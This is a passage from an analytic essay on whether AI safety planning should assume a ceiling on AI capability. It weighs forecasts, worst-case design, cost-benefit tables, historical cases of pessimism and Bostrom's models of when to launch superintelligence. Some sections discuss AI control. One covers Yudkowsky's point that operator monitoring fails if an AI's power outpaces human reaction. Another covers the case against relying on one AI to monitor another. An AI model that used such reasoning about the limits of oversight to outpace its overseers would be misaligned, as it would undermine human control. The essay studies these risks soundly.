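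Cunningham and colleagues cite Clark's prediction in May of a 60% chance that some AI system will be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. According to Digg, his fellow DeepMind founder Shane Legg said on November 25 that the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 was over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%.

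Legg's 65% is far above the forecasting panel's roughly 20% by 2039. Part of the gap comes from definitions. Legg's minimal AGI has to match what people can typically do, while the panel's version has to beat nearly all professionals at their own jobs. The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical results. The rest of the gap is probably real disagreement.

Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* advises readers to discount company insiders' forecasts because companies gain from excitement about their products. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so it also has a stake in people taking the prospect seriously. Academics have a reason to be cautious. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic's essay, says the field earned a bad reputation by promising too much before the "AI winters", periods when interest and funding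 collapsed, and became wary of speculation. Incentives can't explain every forecast, though. Hinton and Bengio work outside the companies, and both have said superintelligence could come in as little as five years.

Collective statements show even less than surveys about how common a view is, because people who disagree don't sign. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned of a real risk that AI's capabilities will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. That is too many people to dismiss as a fringe, but nobody knows how their colleagues would have answered a survey. Opinions on policy don't show what researchers believe about upper limits either. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured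 slowing or stopping frontier development, but some of them may be worried about what present systems can already do rather than about superintelligence.

### When and how high

Legg also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al.), which concludes that nobody can yet reliably forecast how high the ceiling is. He can hold that view and still give a date for minimal AGI, because reaching the typical human level doesn't show how much further machines can go. Two researchers might also agree that machines will eventually far exceed people but give dates 50 years apart.

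The premise of the Capability Caution Principle, that there is no consensus, is clearly true of dates. There is less evidence about upper limits, because most survey questions stop at the human level or attach a deadline to anything beyond it. It would be better to ask researchers how likely it is that any machine will *ever* outperform large groups of experts on nearly every task, and only then ask when. Those who doubt it will happen would also need to explain why, because they might expect governments to ban such machines, which would be an imposed limit rather than a natural one.

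AI researchers may be starting to agree that the human level is not a ceiling. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, written by an academic who attended an event run by the safety non-profit FAR.AI in October 2026, says it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are sure AI won't manage soon. It adds that some researchers say AI will soon surpass people at every cognitive task, yet seem to live as they did before. This is one person's impression, and researchers who attend safety events may not be typical. Even if it is accurate, researchers could still disagree completely about how far above the human level a ceiling might be.

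## Whether to plan as if there were no ceiling

Governments and companies have to set safety rules and budgets for AI before anyone knows how capable it can become. Defenders of the Capability Caution Principle think these plans should not rely on AI's capabilities having a low ceiling.

### Designing for the awkward case

Stefano Ermon, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Conn that people a hundred years ago could hardly have imagined the present, and that when prediction is this hard "it's better to play it safe". Past failures of prediction are a good reason to be uncertain, but they don't show which assumption is the safe one, since people a hundred years ago also expected many things that never arrived. Anders Sandberg concedes that wild dreams about AI have rarely come true.

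In *The capability caution principle and the principle of maximal awkwardness*, Sandberg argues that we should design for the most awkward possibility instead of the most reassuring one. In planning a project, the awkward possibility is that nothing works on time, so a cautious plan leaves room for delays. With a new explosive, it is that the explosive works far too well, so a cautious tester stands as far away as possible. Sandberg thinks AI safety is like the explosive, which favours planning for very capable AI. Even if AI poses no threat to human survival, he says, trading programs smarter than any human trader or identity theft on a huge scale could do serious damage if they arrived tomorrow.

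Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compared AI safety to cryptography, where designers assume the worst case by default. He told Conn that we should assume AI will become "maximally capable" and prepare for that. "If we are wrong we will still be in great shape," he added.

In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky turns the same attitude into a test for engineers. They should imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome. If the AI would then do harm, they should treat that as a bug, however sure they are that it will never have such powers. Yudkowsky compares this to NASA finding that a rare alignment of planets would crash a rocket's software and blow up its engines. NASA would fix the program even if no such alignment were due for a century.

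An AI that programmers monitor and can pause fails Yudkowsky's test, because it is safe only if they can react faster than its power grows. He prefers an AI that pauses itself whenever it gains a new ability and waits for approval. He still finds estimates of an AI's abilities useful, but only for backup measures, such as shielding its hardware from radio signals.

The test is a good way to find hidden assumptions, but few engineers could meet it if it were required. Nobody has shown how to build a useful general system that would be safe with unlimited power. A developer who can't build one must either stop or rely on an estimate of what the system can do.

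### Not counting on a rescue

The principle also applies to assuming a very high ceiling. Sandberg suggests that problems may get harder so quickly as they grow that no system can keep more than about seven things in mind at once. A plan should therefore not depend on having a very capable AI, for instance to monitor another smart system.

This is consistent with his first rule because different parts of a plan fail in different circumstances. Security measures fail if AI is more capable than their designers expected, and a promised technical fix fails if AI is less capable. A careful planner therefore assumes that an attacking AI will be brilliant and a defending AI mediocre, even if the two may turn out to be copies of the same program. By the same reasoning, a country should keep cutting carbon emissions even if it expects a superintelligence to clean up the atmosphere.

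Waiting for a superintelligence to solve problems can be a mistake even if the ceiling is high. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses which problems people could leave to a superintelligence that reliably does what they want. Some problems will arise before such a system exists, and some opportunities to deal with them will close early. Early decisions also set precedents, and some measures take a long time to work.

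### What cryptographers assume

Cryptographers usually assume a ceiling, so they are less extreme than Yampolskiy's comparison suggests. They suppose that an attacker knows how a cipher works and will use the best available attack, but also that no attacker has enough computing power to try every key.

One method, the one-time pad, does not need that second assumption. The sender combines a message with a random key that is as long as the message and is never reused. An attacker who tried every key would get every possible message of that length and could not tell which was real, so even unlimited intelligence would not help. But the two sides must first share a secret key as long as all the messages they will ever want to send, so hardly anyone uses the method. In cryptography, planning for an attacker with no ceiling is possible but usually impractical.

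Designers instead add a large safety margin where it takes little extra work. The standard cipher AES scrambles data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. The longer key requires about 40% more work but gives an attacker $2^{128}$ times as many possibilities to try. Few AI safety measures add so much protection for so little effort.

Public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate secretly over the internet, is less secure in this respect. It depends on some mathematical problems being hard, which nobody has proved. In September, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warned that AI might break it. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not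 an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's new "post-quantum" standards.

Those standards exist because officials planned for a machine that nobody had built. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break today's public-key encryption. The White House budget office's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (OMB, 2024) acknowledges that no such computer is known to exist, but recommends switching to new encryption early because spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them when the computer arrives. The estimated cost for priority federal systems, excluding national security systems, was $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, or about $2 a year per American. A June memo from the office's director, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), told agencies how to carry out a presidential order to speed up the switch.

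This preparation turned out to help against a threat it wasn't meant for, which supports Yampolskiy's general attitude. But the new standards may have weaknesses too. Four days before the joint announcement, Eddy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI quantum findings put future encryption under scrutiny*, reported that Anthropic's Claude had discovered a theoretical quantum attack on two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The standards also protect only systems that use them, and Anthropic and OpenAI have not finished switching theirs. They had expected to finish several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027.

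### The price of preparing for nothing

If the ceiling is low, we will "still be in great shape" only if the needless preparation caused little loss. A small example with invented losses shows how much this matters. It compares a plan that assumes AI will hit a low ceiling with an open plan, which prepares for a high ceiling without predicting one.

| | Loss if the ceiling is high | Loss if the ceiling is low |
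|---|---|---|
| Low-ceiling plan | 1,000 | 0 |
| Open plan | 100 | 20 |

Let $p$ be the probability that the ceiling is high. The open plan has the smaller expected loss when

$$100p + 20(1-p) < 1000p$$

This simplifies to $20 < 920p$, so the open plan is better once the chance of a high ceiling exceeds about 2%. If the loss from needless preparation is 500 instead of 20, the condition becomes $500 < 1400p$, and the threshold rises to about 36%. The next table gives the expected losses at several probabilities.

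| Chance of a high ceiling | Low-ceiling plan | Open plan, if needless preparation costs 20 | Open plan, if it costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 20.8 | 496 |
| 10% | 100 | 28 | 460 |
| 50% | 500 | 60 | 300 |

Someone who is 95% sure that the ceiling is low should still choose the open plan when its possible loss is small, but not when it is 500. A planner who looked only at each plan's worst outcome would choose the open plan in both cases, even if the chance of a high ceiling were one in a billion, because losing 500 is better than losing 1,000.

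The typical respondent to the 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people 30 years after reaching the human level. That is above both thresholds, but it assumes that machines will reach the human level. Genewein and colleagues doubt that AI would stall at exactly that level. They think, with low confidence, that it is more likely either to level off for a while before AGI or to pass fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of superintelligence. Anyone who shares that view can't dismiss either a high ceiling or a long plateau below AGI, and during such a plateau expensive preparations could go unused for decades.

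The harm from needless preparation depends on which measures governments take. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American policy institute RAND, describes both sides. If transformative AI arrives in 2050 and governments began preparing in the 2020s, the apparent downside is that they trained experts and built testing centres early, and these would be useful anyway. But badly designed rules could favour large companies over new ones, hold back AI tools that defend against attacks, and discourage research. Nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued, so planners may underestimate this harm. Yampolskiy's claim is therefore reasonable for testing centres and much less so for sweeping restrictions.

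### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The same calculation works for any set of losses. Let $L$ be the loss from a high ceiling without preparation, $r$ the loss that remains with preparation, and $c$ the cost of needless preparation. The open plan is better when the chance of a high ceiling exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{c}{L - r + c}$$

As $L$ grows, the threshold shrinks towards zero. If $L$ were a billion in the cheap example, a chance of about 2 in 100 million would be enough.

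The philosopher Patrick Lin raised this problem in an interview for *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, 2017). He imagined a catastrophe with a 0.000001% chance of affecting everyone in the world. If it would kill all 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 80, which governments can weigh against other dangers. If the calculation also includes $10^{20}$ people who might live in the future, the expected loss is a trillion lives, which outweighs any ordinary problem. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which an unarmed mugger gets Blaise Pascal's wallet by promising him an astronomically large reward.

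Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. He accepts that Pascal's mugging is a reasonable objection in general, but says it doesn't apply to AI because experts' estimates of the danger are far from tiny. He suggests using the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report that the median machine-learning researcher in an earlier survey gave a 5% probability to outcomes such as human extinction, which is 500,000 times Price's limit.

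Price's reply is convincing about ceilings, because nobody has good evidence that a high one is extremely unlikely. Even a confident argument for a low ceiling would not be enough, since it might be wrong. Suppose the chance of a high ceiling is one in a million if the argument is sound and 50% if it contains a mistake, and there is a 5% chance that it does. The overall chance of a high ceiling is then about 2.5%, just above the threshold in the cheap example. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards estimated 1 in 100.

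However, a high ceiling is only one of the conditions for a disaster. AI must also come close to the ceiling and then cause harm that a particular measure would have prevented. Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, told Conn that the attention people give a risk should depend on how much good the attention would do, not just on the size of the risk. In the example where preparation is cheap, if it reduced the loss from 1,000 only to 900, the threshold would rise from 2% to 17%, and if it achieved nothing, no probability would justify it.

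### Worst cases on both sides

In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2010) rejects worst-case thinking in public policy because it covers only half of a cost-benefit analysis and can support any position or its opposite. When volcanic ash from Iceland grounded flights in 2010, for example, one could imagine planes crashing if they flew and transplant patients dying if they didn't. Schneier also warns that people who can't wait for proof of a danger may act hastily and make things worse. One of his examples is the argument for invading Iraq over weapons that Saddam Hussein might have had.

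Assuming a high ceiling can't tell a government how to respond, because the same assumption supports conflicting policies. A government that imagines losing control of its own AI has a reason to stop development. If it imagines that a rival's AI will become maximally capable, it has a reason to speed up, or even to attack the rival's data centres.

Price points out that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price argues from this that people who dismiss catastrophic AI risk need much stronger evidence than people who warn of it. The argument holds when the proposed response is research or monitoring. But when the response is an attack on another country, a false alarm could itself be a catastrophe, and the comparison with the courts becomes more apt. In the worked example,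 if needless preparation could cause a loss of 1,000, the open plan would be better only if the chance of a high ceiling exceeded about 53%.

Sandberg's rule starts from the potential loss instead of the probability, though he allows people to ignore a risk if they have good reason to think it very unlikely. The rule is open to Schneier's criticism if people apply it only to AI. To apply it fairly, they would also have to ask what the most awkward result of the precaution might be.

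### Nearer harms

Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the Capability Caution Principle, but it bothered him. He told Conn that it seemed to imply an immediate danger from superhuman general AI, and that this would distract people from nearer and probably bigger problems. He worried more about job losses, and about terrorists programming an AI system to kill, than about AI deciding to kill on its own.

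In Conn's second article, Weld argued that danger depends less on how intelligent a system is than on what it can do without supervision. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes because of an automated system far less intelligent than AlphaGo, which can't hurt anyone. If Weld is right, estimates of the ceiling are a poor guide to many present risks, because a low ceiling would not have prevented Knight Capital's loss.

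In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) call the Asilomar principles a "harmful diversion". They argue that talk of unknown future dangers draws attention away from surveillance, discrimination and other documented harms, and from the companies responsible. They also object that invited experts, many with a financial interest in AI, set the agenda without the public. That is a serious criticism of how the principles came about, but it doesn't affect whether it is safe to assume a low ceiling.

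Hoes and Gilardi tested part of the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about existential threats made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or job losses. Throughout the experiments, participants remained more worried about immediate harms than about existential threats.

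The second experiment offered some support for Weld. People who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found no such effect. Both experiments measured what individuals think after reading five headlines. They can't show whether years of such coverage would change how legislators spend their time or how foundations divide their money, where distraction would do the most harm.

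Campaigners may also have a practical reason to talk about more immediate harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public action, and that concern rises when people hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health.

Price replies to the distraction objection by asking why we can't care about both kinds of risk. He grants that time and money are limited, but thinks this favours dealing with the risks together, partly because decisions about today's technology can restrict later choices. One of Weld's own proposals fits this reply. He wanted more research on AI that can explain what it has learned, because a doctor needs to know why a program recommends a treatment, and because nobody should trust an AGI without such explanations.

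### Plans that work either way

Explainable AI is useful whether the ceiling is high or low, and planners can look for other measures like it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes how governments could do so. They would draw up a wide range of AI scenarios, list what they would need to be able to do in each one, and give priority to measures that are valuable in many scenarios or offer cheap protection against the worst ones. Emergency planners in the United States and Britain already make such lists for other disasters.

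The RAND researchers name several measures that pass the first test, including technical expertise within government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination. Some of Weld's concerns lead to similar measures. Governments can wait for signs of job losses before paying extra unemployment benefits, but they need years to build the payment system.

More expensive measures can wait for evidence. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) suggests that developers commit in advance to specific safeguards if their models reach a dangerous capability, such as replacing an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. This doesn't require anyone to assume that models will or won't reach that level.

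The value of waiting depends on how likely a warning is to come in time. In the example where needless preparation costs 500, we can add a third plan that spends 5 on monitoring. If a warning comes in time, planners prepare and lose 100, as they would under the open plan. If the ceiling is high and no warning comes, they lose 1,000. Suppose the chance of a high ceiling is 60% and there are no false alarms.

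| Plan | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Low-ceiling plan | 600 |
| Open plan | 260 |
| Monitoring, with a 90% chance of timely warning | 119 |
| Monitoring, with a 50% chance of timely warning | 335 |

Monitoring is the best plan if warnings are reliable, but worse than preparing at once if they come only half the time. A warning is also useless if nobody acts on it. The RAND researchers suggest reconsidering long timelines when AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or when it has taken over more than half of AI research. But they doubt that such signs should trigger automatic responses. AI has already passed professional exams and done well on tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people argue about what it means when a system reaches one.

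Better tests could weaken that argument. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) later proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that developers could in principle run for a dangerous capability. In one, an AI model would guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Such a test would be slow and expensive, but an amateur's success would be much harder to dismiss than a high score on an exam.

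## Whether assuming a ceiling forfeits benefits

Expecting too little from AI can leave people exposed to danger, and they might also miss some of its benefits. Guruduth Banavar, then a vice president at IBM Research, told Conn in 2017, "I don't want artificial limits on how advanced AI can be." His colleague Francesca Rossi wanted AI that helps people instead of replacing them. She saw no upper limit to what people and AI could do together, because their kinds of intelligence complement each other.

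Rossi's claim could hold for a long time even if AI itself stopped improving. Pen and paper have changed little in centuries, and people still use them to work out new things. Banavar's remark is harder to assess because it could mean any of three things:

- A forecast that AI will soon stop improving discourages people from investing in it.
- Institutions designed for weak AI waste the abilities of strong AI.
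- A deliberate cap keeps people from getting what more capable systems would provide.

Only the forecast and the design depend on an assumption about a natural ceiling. A cap is an imposed limit, and people usually propose one because they think the natural ceiling may be high. The Capability Caution Principle is therefore not an argument against a cap, whatever benefits a cap might forfeit.

Drug trials show how a system designed around expected performance can waste the benefits of something better. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so detecting any benefit takes a huge study. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect. If AI found a drug with five times the usual effect, a trial would need only about one twenty-fifth as many patients, and a rule that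 still required the usual number would delay the drug needlessly. But regulators can change such rules, and they already have faster procedures for very effective treatments. They approved messenger RNA vaccines for Covid in nine months. This kind of waste is usually temporary because the better product already exists and its owner has a strong incentive to push for a change.

A discouraging forecast could do more lasting harm, because nobody can point to an invention that researchers never looked for. People who believed the fast Fourier transform was optimal, for example, had little reason to look for the improvement that AI found in 2026.

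### Two famous cases of pessimism

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the simple neural networks that Frank Rosenblatt had developed. In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold $\theta$. Some tasks are beyond it. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should switch on when exactly one of them is 1:

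1. With both inputs at 0 the total is 0, and the perceptron must stay off, so $\theta$ is at least 0.
2. With one input at 1 it must switch on, so $w_1 > \theta$ and $w_2 > \theta$.
3. Adding these gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$, which is at least $\theta$.
4. With both inputs at 1 it must stay off, so $w_1 + w_2$ can't exceed $\theta$, which contradicts step 3.

A network with an extra layer does this easily. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and a final unit switches on when the first is active and the second is not. Minsky and Papert had proved a limit on one design, but they only guessed that extending it would be "sterile". That guess was wrong, as neural networks with many layers revived in the late 1980s and are the basis of today's AI.

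It is less clear that the book caused the long gap. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran disputes what he calls the official history of the controversy, in which Minsky and Papert showed that progress with neural networks was impossible. He argues that this reading took hold because researchers in a rival approach, symbolic AI, were establishing their field and needed to justify their claim to money and authority. Researchers rewrote the history again after neural networks came back. A reader commenting on *The Perceptron Controversy*, a LessWrong essay, adds that early neural networks would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon anyway. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, it rose about 360-fold between 1969 and 1986. Pessimism probably delayed the theory of how to train such networks more than it delayed useful products.

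In the other famous case, Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the mathematician James Lighthill in the early 1970s for an outsider's view of AI. He spent about two months on it. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and comments by four other scientists. Lighthill approved of automation for specific purposes and of computer models of the nervous system. He was far more dismissive of research on AI for its own sake (Royal Society, *Brain boxes*, 2025).

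Lighthill's main technical argument was about the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider. A program that chooses among ten options at each of 20 steps faces $10^{20}$ sequences, and a computer a thousand times faster could search only three steps further. He concluded that programs succeed only when people build in detailed knowledge of a particular problem. He wrote that machine recognition of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach" and doubted that anyone would produce commercially useful translation programs. In 1989 researchers at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten postcodes. It learned from examples and did not have to search through every combination.

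Lighthill was right on other points. Respected scientists had written to him that a general-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He advised comparing such predictions with the record of earlier ones. He also thought failed promises had embarrassed the field, so overconfidence that machines would become highly capable had itself contributed to the loss of support.

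The damage to British AI was considerable. An archivist's introduction to the report describes a massive loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade. Williams, Galanos and Yang (2024) say in *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* that Edinburgh's AI department, one of the world's leading centres, had only four academic staff by 1979. It expanded again after 1983, when the government responded to a Japanese computing programme with one of its own. But research had continued. A robot at Edinburgh learned to assemble toy models from a heap of parts, and Geoffrey Hinton finished his doctorate there in 1977.

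The harm also had causes other than a forecast. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council had steered the supposedly independent report in advance. The paper also found that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. Someone with that belief might have cut the same projects even if they expected AI to go far. Lighthill later maintained that his report had helped Edinburgh by letting the university reorganise, though he was not a neutral judge.

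These cases partly support Banavar. Pessimism can set back a country's research or a method by years when a few officials control the funding. But today many companies and governments fund AI, and their spending has kept growing despite repeated predictions of a plateau. A pessimistic forecast is more likely to hurt an unfashionable line of research than AI as a whole.

### What more intelligence would buy

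The cost of a ceiling depends on what people could do with the extra intelligence. Amodei borrows an idea from economics, the marginal return, which is what one more unit of something adds while everything else stays the same. An air force with too few planes gains nothing from more pilots. In the same way, more intelligence helps only until something else runs short, and Amodei lists five things that might:

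- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones finish.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- People impose constraints, including laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
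- Physical laws set some limits that nobody can get around.

Intelligence can loosen several of these limits over time, for instance when it is used to design a better particle accelerator or a laboratory test that replaces a slow animal experiment.

Amodei thinks the returns to intelligence are still high in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists knew of CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. He concludes that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

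He doubts that it could deliver a century's progress in one year. Suppose that progress requires 40 rounds of experiments, each building on the last, and each round takes two months. Researchers who could think instantly would still need almost seven years. To finish in one year, they would have to get there in six rounds.

Amodei's evidence for high returns is suggestive but not strong. Scientists who succeed once get better laboratories and more money, which helps them succeed again. And CRISPR looks like an obvious missed opportunity only in hindsight. As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei also has an interest in the answer, and he mentions in the essay the danger of sounding like a propagandist.

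Most of the forecast in Amodei's essay would still hold if each AI system could never get much better than the best human experts. He imagines AI that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs in millions of copies and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. A comment on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, also on LessWrong, objects that he gives no reason for progress to stop at that level. Amodei expects AI to build better AI, but thinks diminishing returns will make the effect smaller than people imagine. If he is wrong about that, a ceiling near the best human level would rule out many more benefits.

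Large benefits may not require more capable systems. Genewein and colleagues describe a "Cognitive Industrialization" in which the abilities of today's best systems become cheap. They conservatively expect the computing cost of a fixed task to fall fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Costs would fall this way even if the best systems never improved, provided that hardware and algorithms kept getting more efficient.

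| AI required | Possible benefit | What else stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Existing narrow programs | Predicted protein structures, as from AlphaFold | Turning a structure into a safe drug |
| Today's general systems, made cheap | Software and mathematical research on demand | People's time to check and use the results |
| Millions of systems at the level of top experts | Prevention of Alzheimer's disease and most cancers, in Amodei's forecast | Experiments, trials and better measurements |
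| Perhaps superintelligence | Restoring old bodies to youth, or copying minds into computers | Either may prove impossible |

The boundary between the last two rows is a guess. Amodei thinks that AI at the level of top experts might double the human lifespan to 150 years, while Genewein and colleagues say that even a superintelligence might not be able to cure ageing.

### The price of waiting

If superintelligence could do what the last row describes, postponing it would mean lives lost. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are forgone when technology develops slowly. He estimated that our supercluster of galaxies has $10^{13}$ stars and that each could support $10^{10}$ people, so $10^{23}$ people could be alive at once. If each lived for a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would forgo more than ten trillion lives.

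Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants to maximise the total number of good lives should put safety ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future would last a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 10 million years.

The conclusion changes on a "person-affecting" view, which in Bostrom's version counts the interests of people who exist now or will exist anyway, but not the loss of people who never come into being. People alive today would not survive a 10-million-year delay, and about 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom (2026) applies this view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, for whom an operation is dangerous but doing nothing is eventually fatal.

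In the simplest calculation, people alive now have 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 years. If $x$ is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\cdot 1400 > 40$$

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

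A risk that is better than never launching may still be worth reducing first. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate before launch, $m_1$ the rate after a successful launch, and $r$ the rate at which safety work reduces the risk $p$. Waiting a little longer lowers the risk at a rate of $rp$. It also means that some people die of other causes who would have survived a launch, a loss of $m_0(1-p)$, less a small correction of $m_1$ for the time people live through while waiting. The two sides balance, and further waiting stops being worthwhile, when the risk falls to

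$$p^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}$$

The table applies Bostrom's formula to a starting risk of 20% that safety work cuts by a tenth each year.

| Average years left without superintelligence | With it | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best time to launch | Risk at that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,400 | 97% | after 8 months | 19% |
| 40 | 60 | 33% | after 11 years | 6% |
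| 400 | 1,400 | 71% | after 24 years | 2% |

How long to wait depends heavily on the size of the benefit. If a natural ceiling limited superintelligence to adding 20 years of life, the same reasoning would favour waiting 11 years instead of eight months. An assumption about the ceiling could therefore forfeit something here, because a government that assumed a low one would underestimate the benefits lost under a ban. Assuming a high ceiling could lead to an equally serious overestimate.

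Bostrom's fuller models account for impatience, risk aversion and safety tests. In these models, the best course is often to move quickly until AGI exists and then pause for months or a few years, because researchers can learn most from the finished system. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing, and calls such a position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's earlier argument shows how much the choice of moral view matters. Under the person-affecting calculation in the table's first row, the best choice is to launch at a 19% risk of killing everyone, but a person who also counted future lives would wait millions of years to reduce that risk to 18%. In the online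 post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom acknowledges that he left this wider analysis for later work, which he may never do.

Averaging life-years is also a problem. Suppose a successful launch had only a one-in-ten chance of bringing the 1,400 years and otherwise changed nothing. Under the formula, a risk of up to 77% would still be acceptable, though few people would stake the rest of their lives on those odds. In Bostrom's models, risk aversion lengthens the wait but doesn't change the overall conclusion. The surgical comparison also leaves out consent. A heart patient can refuse an operation, but a company that launched a superintelligence would be deciding for everyone. Bostrom recognises that old and sick people have more reason to accept the gamble than young and healthy ones.

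### How much bounded systems could deliver

Bostrom's simplest models compare superintelligence with a world where medicine stays as it is. People who would prevent superintelligence, such as the physicist Anthony Aguirre, reply that less capable or more specialised AI could provide most of what people want. Lighthill had already given a similar example of successful automation, an aircraft landing system that used ordinary control engineering to outperform human pilots, with a required failure rate below one in ten million. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is just as specialised.

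If bounded systems also slowed ageing, far fewer people would die while waiting for superintelligence. In the last row of the table of launch times, cutting the death rate by 90% raises the average time left to live from 40 years to 400, and the best wait from eight months to 24 years. Bostrom accepts this reasoning but doubts that such treatments will arrive soon, because trials take time and treatments then have to reach billions of people. On his assumptions, superintelligence would still have value even if people had 400 years left, as the 71% shows, so bounded systems weaken the case for building it quickly much more than the case for building it at all.

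AlphaFold may also be a misleading model for the rest of medicine. It had a clear question and many thousands of known structures to learn from, but no comparable data exist on cures for Alzheimer's. Amodei calls it a narrow tool in a narrow domain, and expects most of the gains to come from AI that works as a biologist, choosing the questions and directing the experiments. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay, puts the AI he credits with these benefits at the same level of capability as the AI that makes him worry about civilisation. If he is right, a cap low enough to remove the danger would also remove most of the benefits he forecasts. Limiting what the systems may do, or who may use them, might still reduce the danger while keeping the benefits.

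Experiments could settle part of this. A funder could randomly assign research groups to use specialised programs, last year's general AI or the newest model, give them equal laboratory budgets, and count the discoveries that other groups later confirm. If the newest model added little, that would suggest laboratory capacity limits discovery more than intelligence does, and a cap at the present level would forfeit little. If each generation clearly reduced the number of experiments needed, a cap would forfeit more. Evaluators would also have to test the same systems for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, to find out whether they appear before, alongside or after the medical benefits.

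## How ethical priorities change with the height of the ceiling

How much a cap on AI would forfeit depends partly on how capable machines could otherwise become. So do many other ethical questions, from who should answer for a machine's mistakes to whether a machine could have rights. Four possible ceilings are worth comparing:

- With a ceiling near the human level, the best systems would be about as capable overall as a typical person. The mathematical results of 2026 already strain this assumption, but it could still hold for work that no program can check.
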